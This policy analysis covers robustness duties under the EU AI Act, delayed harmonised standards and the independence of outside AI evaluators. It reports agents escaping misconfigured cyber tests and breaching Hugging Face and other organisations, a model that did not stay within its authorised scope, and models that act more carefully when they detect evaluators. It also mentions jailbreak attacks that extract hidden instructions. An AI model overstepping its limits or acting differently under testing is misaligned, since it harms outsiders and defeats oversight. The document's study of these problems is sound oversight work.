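
The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to make high-risk AI systems robust before selling them. These include many systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical scanners. The Act offers evidence on whether governance can later supply what robustness researchers leave out. By October 2026, the Act had assigned many responsibilities, but the EU had no defined acceptable failure rate and no published standard for robustness.

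### An "appropriate level"

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it gives no figures. It directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, which Tamponi and colleagues take as an acknowledgement that such tools are still lacking.

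The article also splits what machine learning researchers call robustness between two paragraphs. One requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The other, on cybersecurity, covers outsiders who poison a model's training data or design inputs to make it fail. A researcher who attacks image classifiers would say she tests robustness, but under the Act her results are mainly evidence about cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the legal terms with the research.

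The division affects what companies have to show. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) would still have to show that the system copes with faults and unexpected conditions.

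### From the law to the provider

European product law, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe it, usually states the result a product must achieve and leaves the technical details to standards. The AI Act follows this pattern. Legislators set the aim, and the European Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that, in the words of its *General FAQ*, "translate legal requirements into technical specifications". Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching parts of the law. Providers may also prove compliance in other ways.

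The provider then chooses the tests and thresholds. In most cases it assesses its own compliance, though some systems need approval from an outside body. National authorities check systems on the market and, once the duties apply, can impose fines of up to €15 million.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to describe procedures and leave the hardest questions to providers, who would choose the metrics, the balance between them, the test data and the acceptable result. They expect this because European standards committees usually avoid contested value judgements and scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates for the many different uses of AI.

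Suppose two companies make systems that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The first tests its system on images from one unfamiliar hospital and accepts a fall in accuracy of up to five percentage points. The second uses images from ten unfamiliar hospitals and accepts a fall of up to two points. The first system loses four points and goes on sale, while the second loses three and is held back, although it did better on a broader test. Both companies followed a documented procedure. To object to the first company's threshold, an authority would have to decide for itself how large a fall is appropriate.

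A guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes the provider's task in more detail. The guide is not binding, and AESIA wrote it for companies to use until harmonised standards arrive. A provider first decides how robust the system needs to be and how to measure this. It then plans and runs experiments, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system is robust enough. In one example, a company is building a system to help decide which employees to promote, and its design team sets the thresholds. The example mentions no role for the employees in this process.

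Another example is software that detects false reports, where the worst mistake is to dismiss a true one. The provider randomly changes 5% of the words in each report and checks whether the classification changes. This is a reasonable test of natural robustness, but it would reveal little about how the software handles someone who searches for the words that make a false report look true. AESIA covers attacks in a separate guide on cybersecurity, so a provider who read only the robustness guide could miss them.

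AESIA's procedure resembles the linked view, because the provider sets the target before the test. But if the system fails, the provider may improve it and also rethink the experiments or the data collection, repeating the process until the system meets the target. With enough repeats, an inadequate system could pass by chance. A provider can avoid this by keeping some data for a single final test, and a standard could require providers to do so.

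### What the Act does settle

The Act is much more specific about responsibilities than about thresholds. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) identifies 23 duties that refer to robustness, safety, cybersecurity or related matters such as misuse. It assigns fifteen to providers of high-risk systems (although its table marks only fourteen) and four to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The rest concern public authorities, the outside bodies that assess products, and the organisations that use the systems.

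These duties answer many questions robustness papers leave open. The provider must look for foreseeable risks, let people interrupt the system safely, and report robustness metrics and their limitations in the instructions for use. It must also notify the authorities of serious incidents and investigate whether its system caused them. National authorities need expertise in safety and cybersecurity. A hospital that buys a high-risk system can therefore find out who is responsible for it and who checks it.

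The AI Act doesn't specify a tolerable failure rate and instead uses qualifiers such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "suitable". Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues suggest that providers use an assurance case to explain why their measures are suitable for a particular setting.

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues give the example of attacks in which certain combinations of characters make a language model swear or reveal hidden instructions. Engineers could start with a simple filter for suspicious characters, refine it by testing which combinations affect their own model, and eventually retrain the model, which would make it more robust but cost more. An assurance case would record why they stopped at a particular stage. Article 15 doesn't specify which stage is enough, so a small company and a regulator could read the same assurance case and reach different conclusions. The framework is also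 unfinished, and the researchers acknowledge that people still have to write the arguments by hand.

### Why a general standard stays vague

Tamponi and colleagues blame much of the vagueness on the attempt to cover every kind of AI system with the same standards. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on risks common to AI systems in general, and for specifications for particular fields where relevant. Where a standard cannot cover every use, it should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's own scientists, favoured a small number of general requirements that would still be clear and prescriptive enough to apply in practice. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

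The only international document on robustness that Europe had adopted when they wrote supports their doubts. It describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system does, and it covers only neural networks. Copyright also restricts access to it, so researchers often work from other definitions, which is a small but practical reason why research and regulation use the word differently.

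They hoped for more detail from a later part of the same international series. That part, ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers statistical methods. These could help a provider decide how many X-rays to test, but they are too general to show which hospitals' X-rays matter.

Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers of guidance. General standards would define common terms and principles. Separate standards for individual fields, such as healthcare, would identify the changes that systems in each field are likely to meet, their causes and possible remedies. Under these, the standards organisations would keep a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks. Providers could propose new methods and report their experience between official updates. The repository would also cover sandboxes, in which authorities supervise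 tests under realistic conditions.

For a system that reads CT scans, a general standard might require the provider to state which aspect of performance should stay stable. The healthcare standard would list changes such as a different scanner, radiation dose or patient size, and the repository would point to suitable tests.

This would reduce the difference between the two tuberculosis tests, because both companies would have to consider the same changes. Their thresholds might still differ just as much. Tamponi and colleagues want guidance on setting thresholds, but in their framework the provider still chooses among the options. Providers also have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass, so someone independent would have to review the proposals. The framework is untested, and it would require many more documents from committees that have struggled to finish the first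 set.

### The standard that changed its subject

CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives a later deadline of August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure to save time. The two organisations can publish an AI standard without a final formal vote if the draft was approved at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote on it.

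In December 2025, AESIA told companies to expect a foundational standard on accuracy and robustness, then in draft as prEN 18229-2. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a record from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), also lists the draft under accuracy and robustness and says its comment period closed in January 2026. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. The data sheet's list of major drafts included none for robustness.

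Robustness now has its own project, Part 5 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*. A record from DIN, the German standards organisation, gives its start date as 4 August 2026. According to DIN, accuracy became Part 4 on the same day. An older DIN record still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary about transparency. The drafters may be reusing earlier text, so some of Part 5 may have been written before August.

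| Subject | Document | Status in the latest records |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, including attacks on models | prEN 18282 | Enquiry began May 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development, July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | Part 4 of EN 18229 | New project, August 2026 |
| Robustness | Part 5 of EN 18229 | New project, August 2026 |

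The first standard that CEN-CENELEC published in support of the Act was on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists it as applying as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026. The standard covers how a company organises its work, and following it creates no presumption that a system is robust enough.

The cybersecurity draft is closer to what robustness researchers study. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers inputs designed to fool a model, poisoned data and attacks on confidentiality, and is meant to provide objective criteria for some decisions about technical solutions. The draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went to national bodies in May, and publication is planned for January 2027. Europe may therefore have a standard on deliberate attacks well before it has one on ordinary faults and changes.

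The delays also led the EU to postpone duties under the law, in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. Most high-risk duties had been due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators explained in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) that late standards, and delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment, had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

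### Two designs that don't wait for a standard

The EU has different rules for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires developers of models that pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that the article gives little detail about these protocols and tools. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

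Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer sets out in writing how it will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and proceeds with a model only if the risks meet those criteria. Its safeguards should also be robust enough to withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. This is close to the linked view, because a bad result has an agreed consequence. But the developer writes its own criteria, and Tamponi and colleagues find that neither the Code nor the Act specifies robustness, or how to assess it, in enough detail.

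In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 divides the work into four functions. Organisations govern by assigning responsibilities and setting policies, map by studying where the system will operate, measure by testing it, and manage by deciding how to respond to the results. Governing continues throughout the other three. El Filali and Bedar explain that organisations should document the test sets, metrics and tools they use for measuring, and that the results feed into decisions about governance. NIST doesn't specify how much evaluation is enough.

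Like the linked view, NIST's framework keeps measuring and governing separate but connected. It is voluntary, though, and an organisation can follow it faithfully while setting a very generous tolerance. The Code gives outsiders more influence because developers report to the EU's AI Office, but its safety chapter covers only the most capable general-purpose models. That chapter doesn't cover a hospital classifier, although the classifier's maker could use NIST's framework.

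El Filali and Bedar attribute the regulators' restraint to how quickly evaluation methods change. That is a good reason to keep lists of attacks out of legislation, but a weaker reason to leave out how much harm is tolerable. A new jailbreak can make a test obsolete within weeks, but a hospital doesn't have to change how many missed tuberculosis cases it accepts each time someone invents an attack.

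### Failure of separation, or sensible delegation

This history gives some support to critics of the separation between robustness testing and governance. Legislators required robustness in 2024, and more than two years later the standard for demonstrating it was only a new project. If researchers had spent the previous decade connecting their tests to particular uses and tolerable failure rates, the standards committees would have had more research to draw on.

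This seems to be at most part of the explanation, because other standards were delayed too. Those on risk management and transparency were also unfinished in July 2026, and neither depends much on robustness research. The accuracy standard became a separate project on the same day as the robustness standard, although the basic measures of accuracy are much older and simpler. The cybersecurity draft was the first of these to reach the enquiry stage, even though it draws on attack research, the work that critics consider most detached from practice. Slow negotiations and a large workload could explain most of the delay. Luxembourg's data sheet listed 35 European AI standards in development, and national authorities were late as well.

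Supporters of delegation can reply that the Act leaves detail to experts for good reason. Legislators in 2024 couldn't have listed the attacks of 2027, and no single permitted failure rate would suit both an exam-marking program and a medical scanner. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that delegation has worked in many traditional product sectors, but they think AI is harder because its performance depends so much on context and value judgements.

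This defence is convincing for the choice of tests but less so for what counts as an acceptable result, because nobody with public authority has to set that threshold in advance. Legislators wrote "appropriate", standards committees tend to avoid value judgements, and national authorities mostly check after a product is on sale. The decision therefore falls to the provider, who loses money if the threshold is strict. The Act makes some people responsible for checking the result and others for answering for harm, but the linked view also requires an agreed threshold, and the Act relies on the provider to set a reasonable one.

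If the standards committees set the threshold, their legitimacy would be in question. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the transparency of AI standardisation, and the complainant had also asked the Commission about the range of experts on the committee. These concerns would be more serious if the committee decided how many wrong diagnoses patients must accept. A health regulator could set that number after consulting doctors and patients, and the committee could then specify how to test whether systems meet it.

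### What later decisions could reveal

The earliest evidence may come from a different part of the Act. The July amendment bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review. It covers systems designed to produce this material. It also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly allow users to produce it without significant technical modification, if they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this. Whether a system in the second group is legal depends partly on how well its safeguards resist misuse. For example, an authority may have to decide whether a filter that fails once in a hundred attempts is reliable when a user can try a hundred times.

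The robustness standard will be informative if it explains how to derive a threshold from the harm a system could do, or refers providers to more specific standards that do. If it only tells providers to choose a threshold and document it, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues will have been right to expect procedural guidance. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* already describes the accuracy project as not specific to any sector. Tamponi and colleagues note that the Commission's reviewers check whether the mandatory parts of a standard leave room for arbitrary choices. If the Commission refused to cite a vague robustness standard, that would show the check has some effect.

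Under the postponed timetable, authorities can't enforce Article 15 before December 2027. Even then, a fine for missing documents would show little about whether the law can set an acceptable level of robustness. If an authority rejected a carefully documented threshold as too lax, other providers would learn something about what "appropriate" means, though only after a system had gone on sale. If authorities in two countries reached opposite conclusions about similar systems with the same test results, more testing could not resolve the disagreement, which would have to be about how much harm is acceptable.

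## Who runs the tests and who must act on them

Providers covered by the AI Act mostly assess their own systems. Even when an outside evaluator does the testing, the developer often hires the evaluator, controls what it can see and decides what to do about its findings. A developer could misuse any of these powers without making any measurement inaccurate.

Suppose the bank with the new chatbot hires a security firm, which reports that 3% of attempts get past the model, below the bank's limit of 5%. A customer who reads the report can't tell whether the bank turned away a stricter firm, whether the firm tested the version that customers use, or whether another firm found a rate of 9% and wasn't allowed to disclose it. The customer also can't tell whether anyone would have stopped the release at 9%.

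### Who hires the evaluators

Evaluators sign contracts with the AI companies whose products they test, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. She wondered what they avoid saying as a result. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, told a state Senate hearing about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

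METR's position suggests that this pressure doesn't depend on fees. METR says it takes no payment from the companies apart from free use of their products, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. But it needs access to unreleased models, and it has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

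The consulting firm Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture's evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees. Accenture already had an agreement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. A firm that earns money when businesses adopt a product has a reason not to alarm them about it. NPR found that the companies' press releases didn't mention the potential conflict.

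Banning every such connection could leave only evaluators who don't know how to test the model. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear plants, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies.

Changing who pays evaluators might help. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the current arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. The fund would remove the pressure from fees, but METR would still need the companies' permission to test unreleased models. A public body that assigned evaluators and guaranteed their access would deal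 with both problems.

For now, several evaluators follow AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes questions about conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these rules have large gaps. In his invented example, a man gives his sister his shares in their AI company, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation. Their father, who also invested in the company, funds the organisation through his charity. While the man is evaluating the company's model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers, and that the standard lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

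The example shows what a set of rules might allow, not that an evaluator has softened a report. It is still a fair test of the rules, because readers of a favourable report have no other way to rule out such pressure. The problem Bak-Coleman raises about future access is harder to fix by disclosure, because an evaluator that declares its hope of working with the company again still has that hope.

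### What access provides

AI companies have begun to promise evaluators more access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that this access produces useful results. Access lets an evaluator gather evidence, but how much it gathers also depends on time, staff and whether the model behaves normally during the test.

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with Astra before its public release. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit and then received only four business days, according to its disclosure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

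If a test is short, a clean result can be very weak evidence that a model's safeguards work. Suppose a team has a 10% chance, each working day, of finding a particular way past them. It has an 88% chance of finding it within 20 days but only a 34% chance within four. If the team finds nothing in four days, the weakness may well be there. Reporting how long the team worked lets readers allow for this, but they still lack the evidence a longer test would have provided.

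Longer access may not be enough without the right people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving them none. He thinks auditors mainly need to talk to employees, and that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team.

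Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams, so they can question staff and watch development as it happens. Chiodo worries that evaluators who share an office and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". A company could rotate evaluators every few months to reduce this risk, but each newcomer would have to learn how the company works.

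Insider status might even change the measurements. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator using an employee's account might sometimes see more careful behaviour than the public does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

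Customers can have trouble getting access too. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly bought a licence for an AI product whose terms forbade any "test or review" of it. The school got the clause removed after last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues point out that a federal agency could not properly have accepted such a term for a high-stakes system, because procurement rules direct agencies to preserve their ability to test what they buy. A hospital could insist on the same right in its contract if its staff read the terms before signing.

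Researchers without a contract have less protection. California's 2025 report on advanced AI found that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the report favoured a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who test systems independently.

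### Who may publish the results

Letting a company choose which evaluations to publish can mislead readers even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of five evaluators independently has a 70% chance of finding it. There is an 83% chance that at least one of them will miss it, which would give the company a clean report to publish.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control. Amodei's proposal would let embedded evaluators publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that even reserving a right to redact defeats the purpose. Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial question.

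Chiodo's position is too strict for some robustness tests, because a full record of successful attacks could help future attackers. A better safeguard is to let someone outside the company check what it has removed. Anthropic's proposal for legislation, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), includes a similar check. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review that covers whether the redactions were appropriate. They could also publish concerns about the company's conduct during the review.

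### What the new American rules require

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing. AB 1405 regulates everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. SB 813 creates an additional, voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks.

AB 1405 addresses part of Bak-Coleman's complaint. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not accept an audit if a financial, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. That seems to cover a pending job offer from the company. They also may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. From January 2029, only registered auditors may do this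 work, and the state can deregister those who break the rules.

However, these rules apply only to audits of controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An attack test on a chatbot's filter might not be covered if no state law required the filter.

SB 813 lets the audited company pay the auditor at market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This stops a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from choosing a different auditor next year. Audits are also voluntary under the bill's text, which is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The designated organisations must send the state annual reports on their methods and funding, but they don't have to publish their findings.

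The law gives companies one incentive to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law doesn't mention the audit's result. A court would presumably want to know it, but a company's lawyers could still see value in an audit that was easy to pass.

An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish audit standards, according to the Assembly committee's description in July. The commission's advanced standards would have had to include criteria for a system's robustness, and for whether its level of risk was appropriate given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the severity of the possible harm. The final law has no commission and doesn't mention robustness. Working groups will help the state identify standards, and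 organisations that apply for the special status will propose their own benchmarks and metrics. California has therefore specified who may audit in much more detail than what result an auditor should accept.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. NPR reports that the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices.

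California may soon require more. Newsom ordered state officials to consult experts on stronger laws, and in November they published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It proposes that the state set baseline standards for developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license evaluators and consider assigning them to companies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that evaluators would give regulators their unredacted findings. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

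| | Must a developer accept outside testing? | What could follow from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | No | The auditor's report must include remedies for any defects |
| SB 813 | No | The law sets no consequence, though a court may consider the audit |
| White House accord | Only by voluntary pledge | Whatever the company decides |
| California's November proposals | Yes | In an emergency, the state could order a shutdown |

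A shutdown order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. It would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Under this proposal, a named authority could act against a company's wishes, but only in extreme cases. The order would not apply to a bank's chatbot that lets through 7% of frauds when the limit is 5%. The response to such ordinary failures would depend largely on whether the baseline standards included thresholds.

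Requiring tests doesn't guarantee useful ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote the article, has also said that companies tend to do the minimum when they test only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests done just for show. Both could be right, because companies can satisfy a law that only requires an audit by buying the cheapest one, but requiring a particular result gives them a reason to fix their products, and perhaps also to game the test.

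### When a result stops a release

Two decisions in 2026 show how much still depends on the developer. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

This is good evidence that internal tests can influence a release even when no law requires the company to act on them, but weaker evidence that they will do so next time. OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and made the decision, and outsiders can't tell from one case whether it followed a fixed rule or weighed the pros and cons of that particular release. Outsiders usually have to rely on what companies disclose. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), for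 example, analyses publicly available evidence of how companies respond to evaluations.

Anthropic had pledged in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced the policy with one under which it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

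A reasonable argument for the new condition is that if one company pauses while its rivals continue, the public may face the same danger from a less careful developer. But the condition makes the commitment a much weaker decision rule. If every developer adopted it, at most one could have a significant lead over all the others, so at most one would have to pause, and none would if the leading companies were close together. The same alarming test result could lead to a pause one year and no action the next, depending on whether a competitor had caught up.

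A law that applied to every major developer could remove much of this difficulty, since a company that paused would know its rivals faced the same rule. Amodei proposed something similar in June 2026. The Assembly committee quotes him as saying that advanced models should undergo mandatory testing, and that authorities should block or reverse their release if they don't meet high safety standards. That would turn a test result into a legal limit, although somebody would still have to define "high", and the requirement might not bind developers abroad.

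### When the tests harm outsiders

In 2026, some evaluations also harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part. Jefferson Public Radio reports that AI agents attacked the websites of businesses and government bodies while companies were testing the agents' ability to hack. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the company publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). This order of events raises questions about monitoring and notification.

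Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The dates don't show when Anthropic first knew about the breaches. Either it didn't know for months, which would mean its monitoring was inadequate, or it knew and should have told the public sooner.

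California law gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the November recommendations would shorten this to 48 hours. A shorter deadline would help only after somebody had noticed the incident, so if the period starts at the developer's discovery, a 48-hour limit would not have closed the four-day gap in July. Developers would also need a duty to watch their tests closely enough to notice when an agent leaves the test environment.

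The definition of a reportable incident also matters. In his order, Newsom asked the experts to consider extending the definition of a critical safety incident to loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Even when an incident is reported to the state, the victim still needs to be told, because it may have to change passwords or warn customers that day.

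A court may decide who is responsible for the damage. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks its agents carried out. A lawsuit can compensate victims and make other companies more careful, but it comes too late to stop a test that is going wrong.

These were failures of both testing and governance. A misconfigured test environment is a technical fault that engineers can fix, but deciding whether to run a dangerous test, who must watch it, who can stop it and whom to notify is governance. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo,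 which evaluates AI models, wants to become an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is sound. It is less certain that an embedded evaluator would have noticed the problem or had the authority to intervene.

### The reply from the separation view

A supporter of separation can accept all of this and deny that it counts against robustness research. SecureBio needed more days with the model, and a better paper on attacks would not have provided them. A robustness researcher also cannot write an evaluator's employment rules, prevent Anthropic from revising its policy or decide when OpenAI should notify a victim. On this view, the remedies are independent funding, guaranteed access and authorities who can act on a result. Researchers can keep studying how models fail, and might do it better if nobody expects them to design institutions as well.

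This reply is right about most of the cases. Adding a discussion of governance to a robustness paper would not have changed any of these decisions, though some supporters of the integration view could think it would. For example, the worried evaluators Bauer-Kahan described would still have needed the companies' permission to return.

But the new institutions would need researchers' help. A regulator setting a minimum testing period has to know how quickly evaluators find weaknesses and how much more they miss in four days than in 20. Robustness researchers could provide this information by recording how long each successful attack took to find, which few people outside the field can measure.

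Better institutions also can't correct a test that measures the wrong behaviour. Steinhardt says the field doesn't really know how to deal with models that adapt to the person testing them. Even if a state assigned the evaluators, paid them from a common fund and gave them 20 days, they might still approve a model that behaves worse once testing ends.
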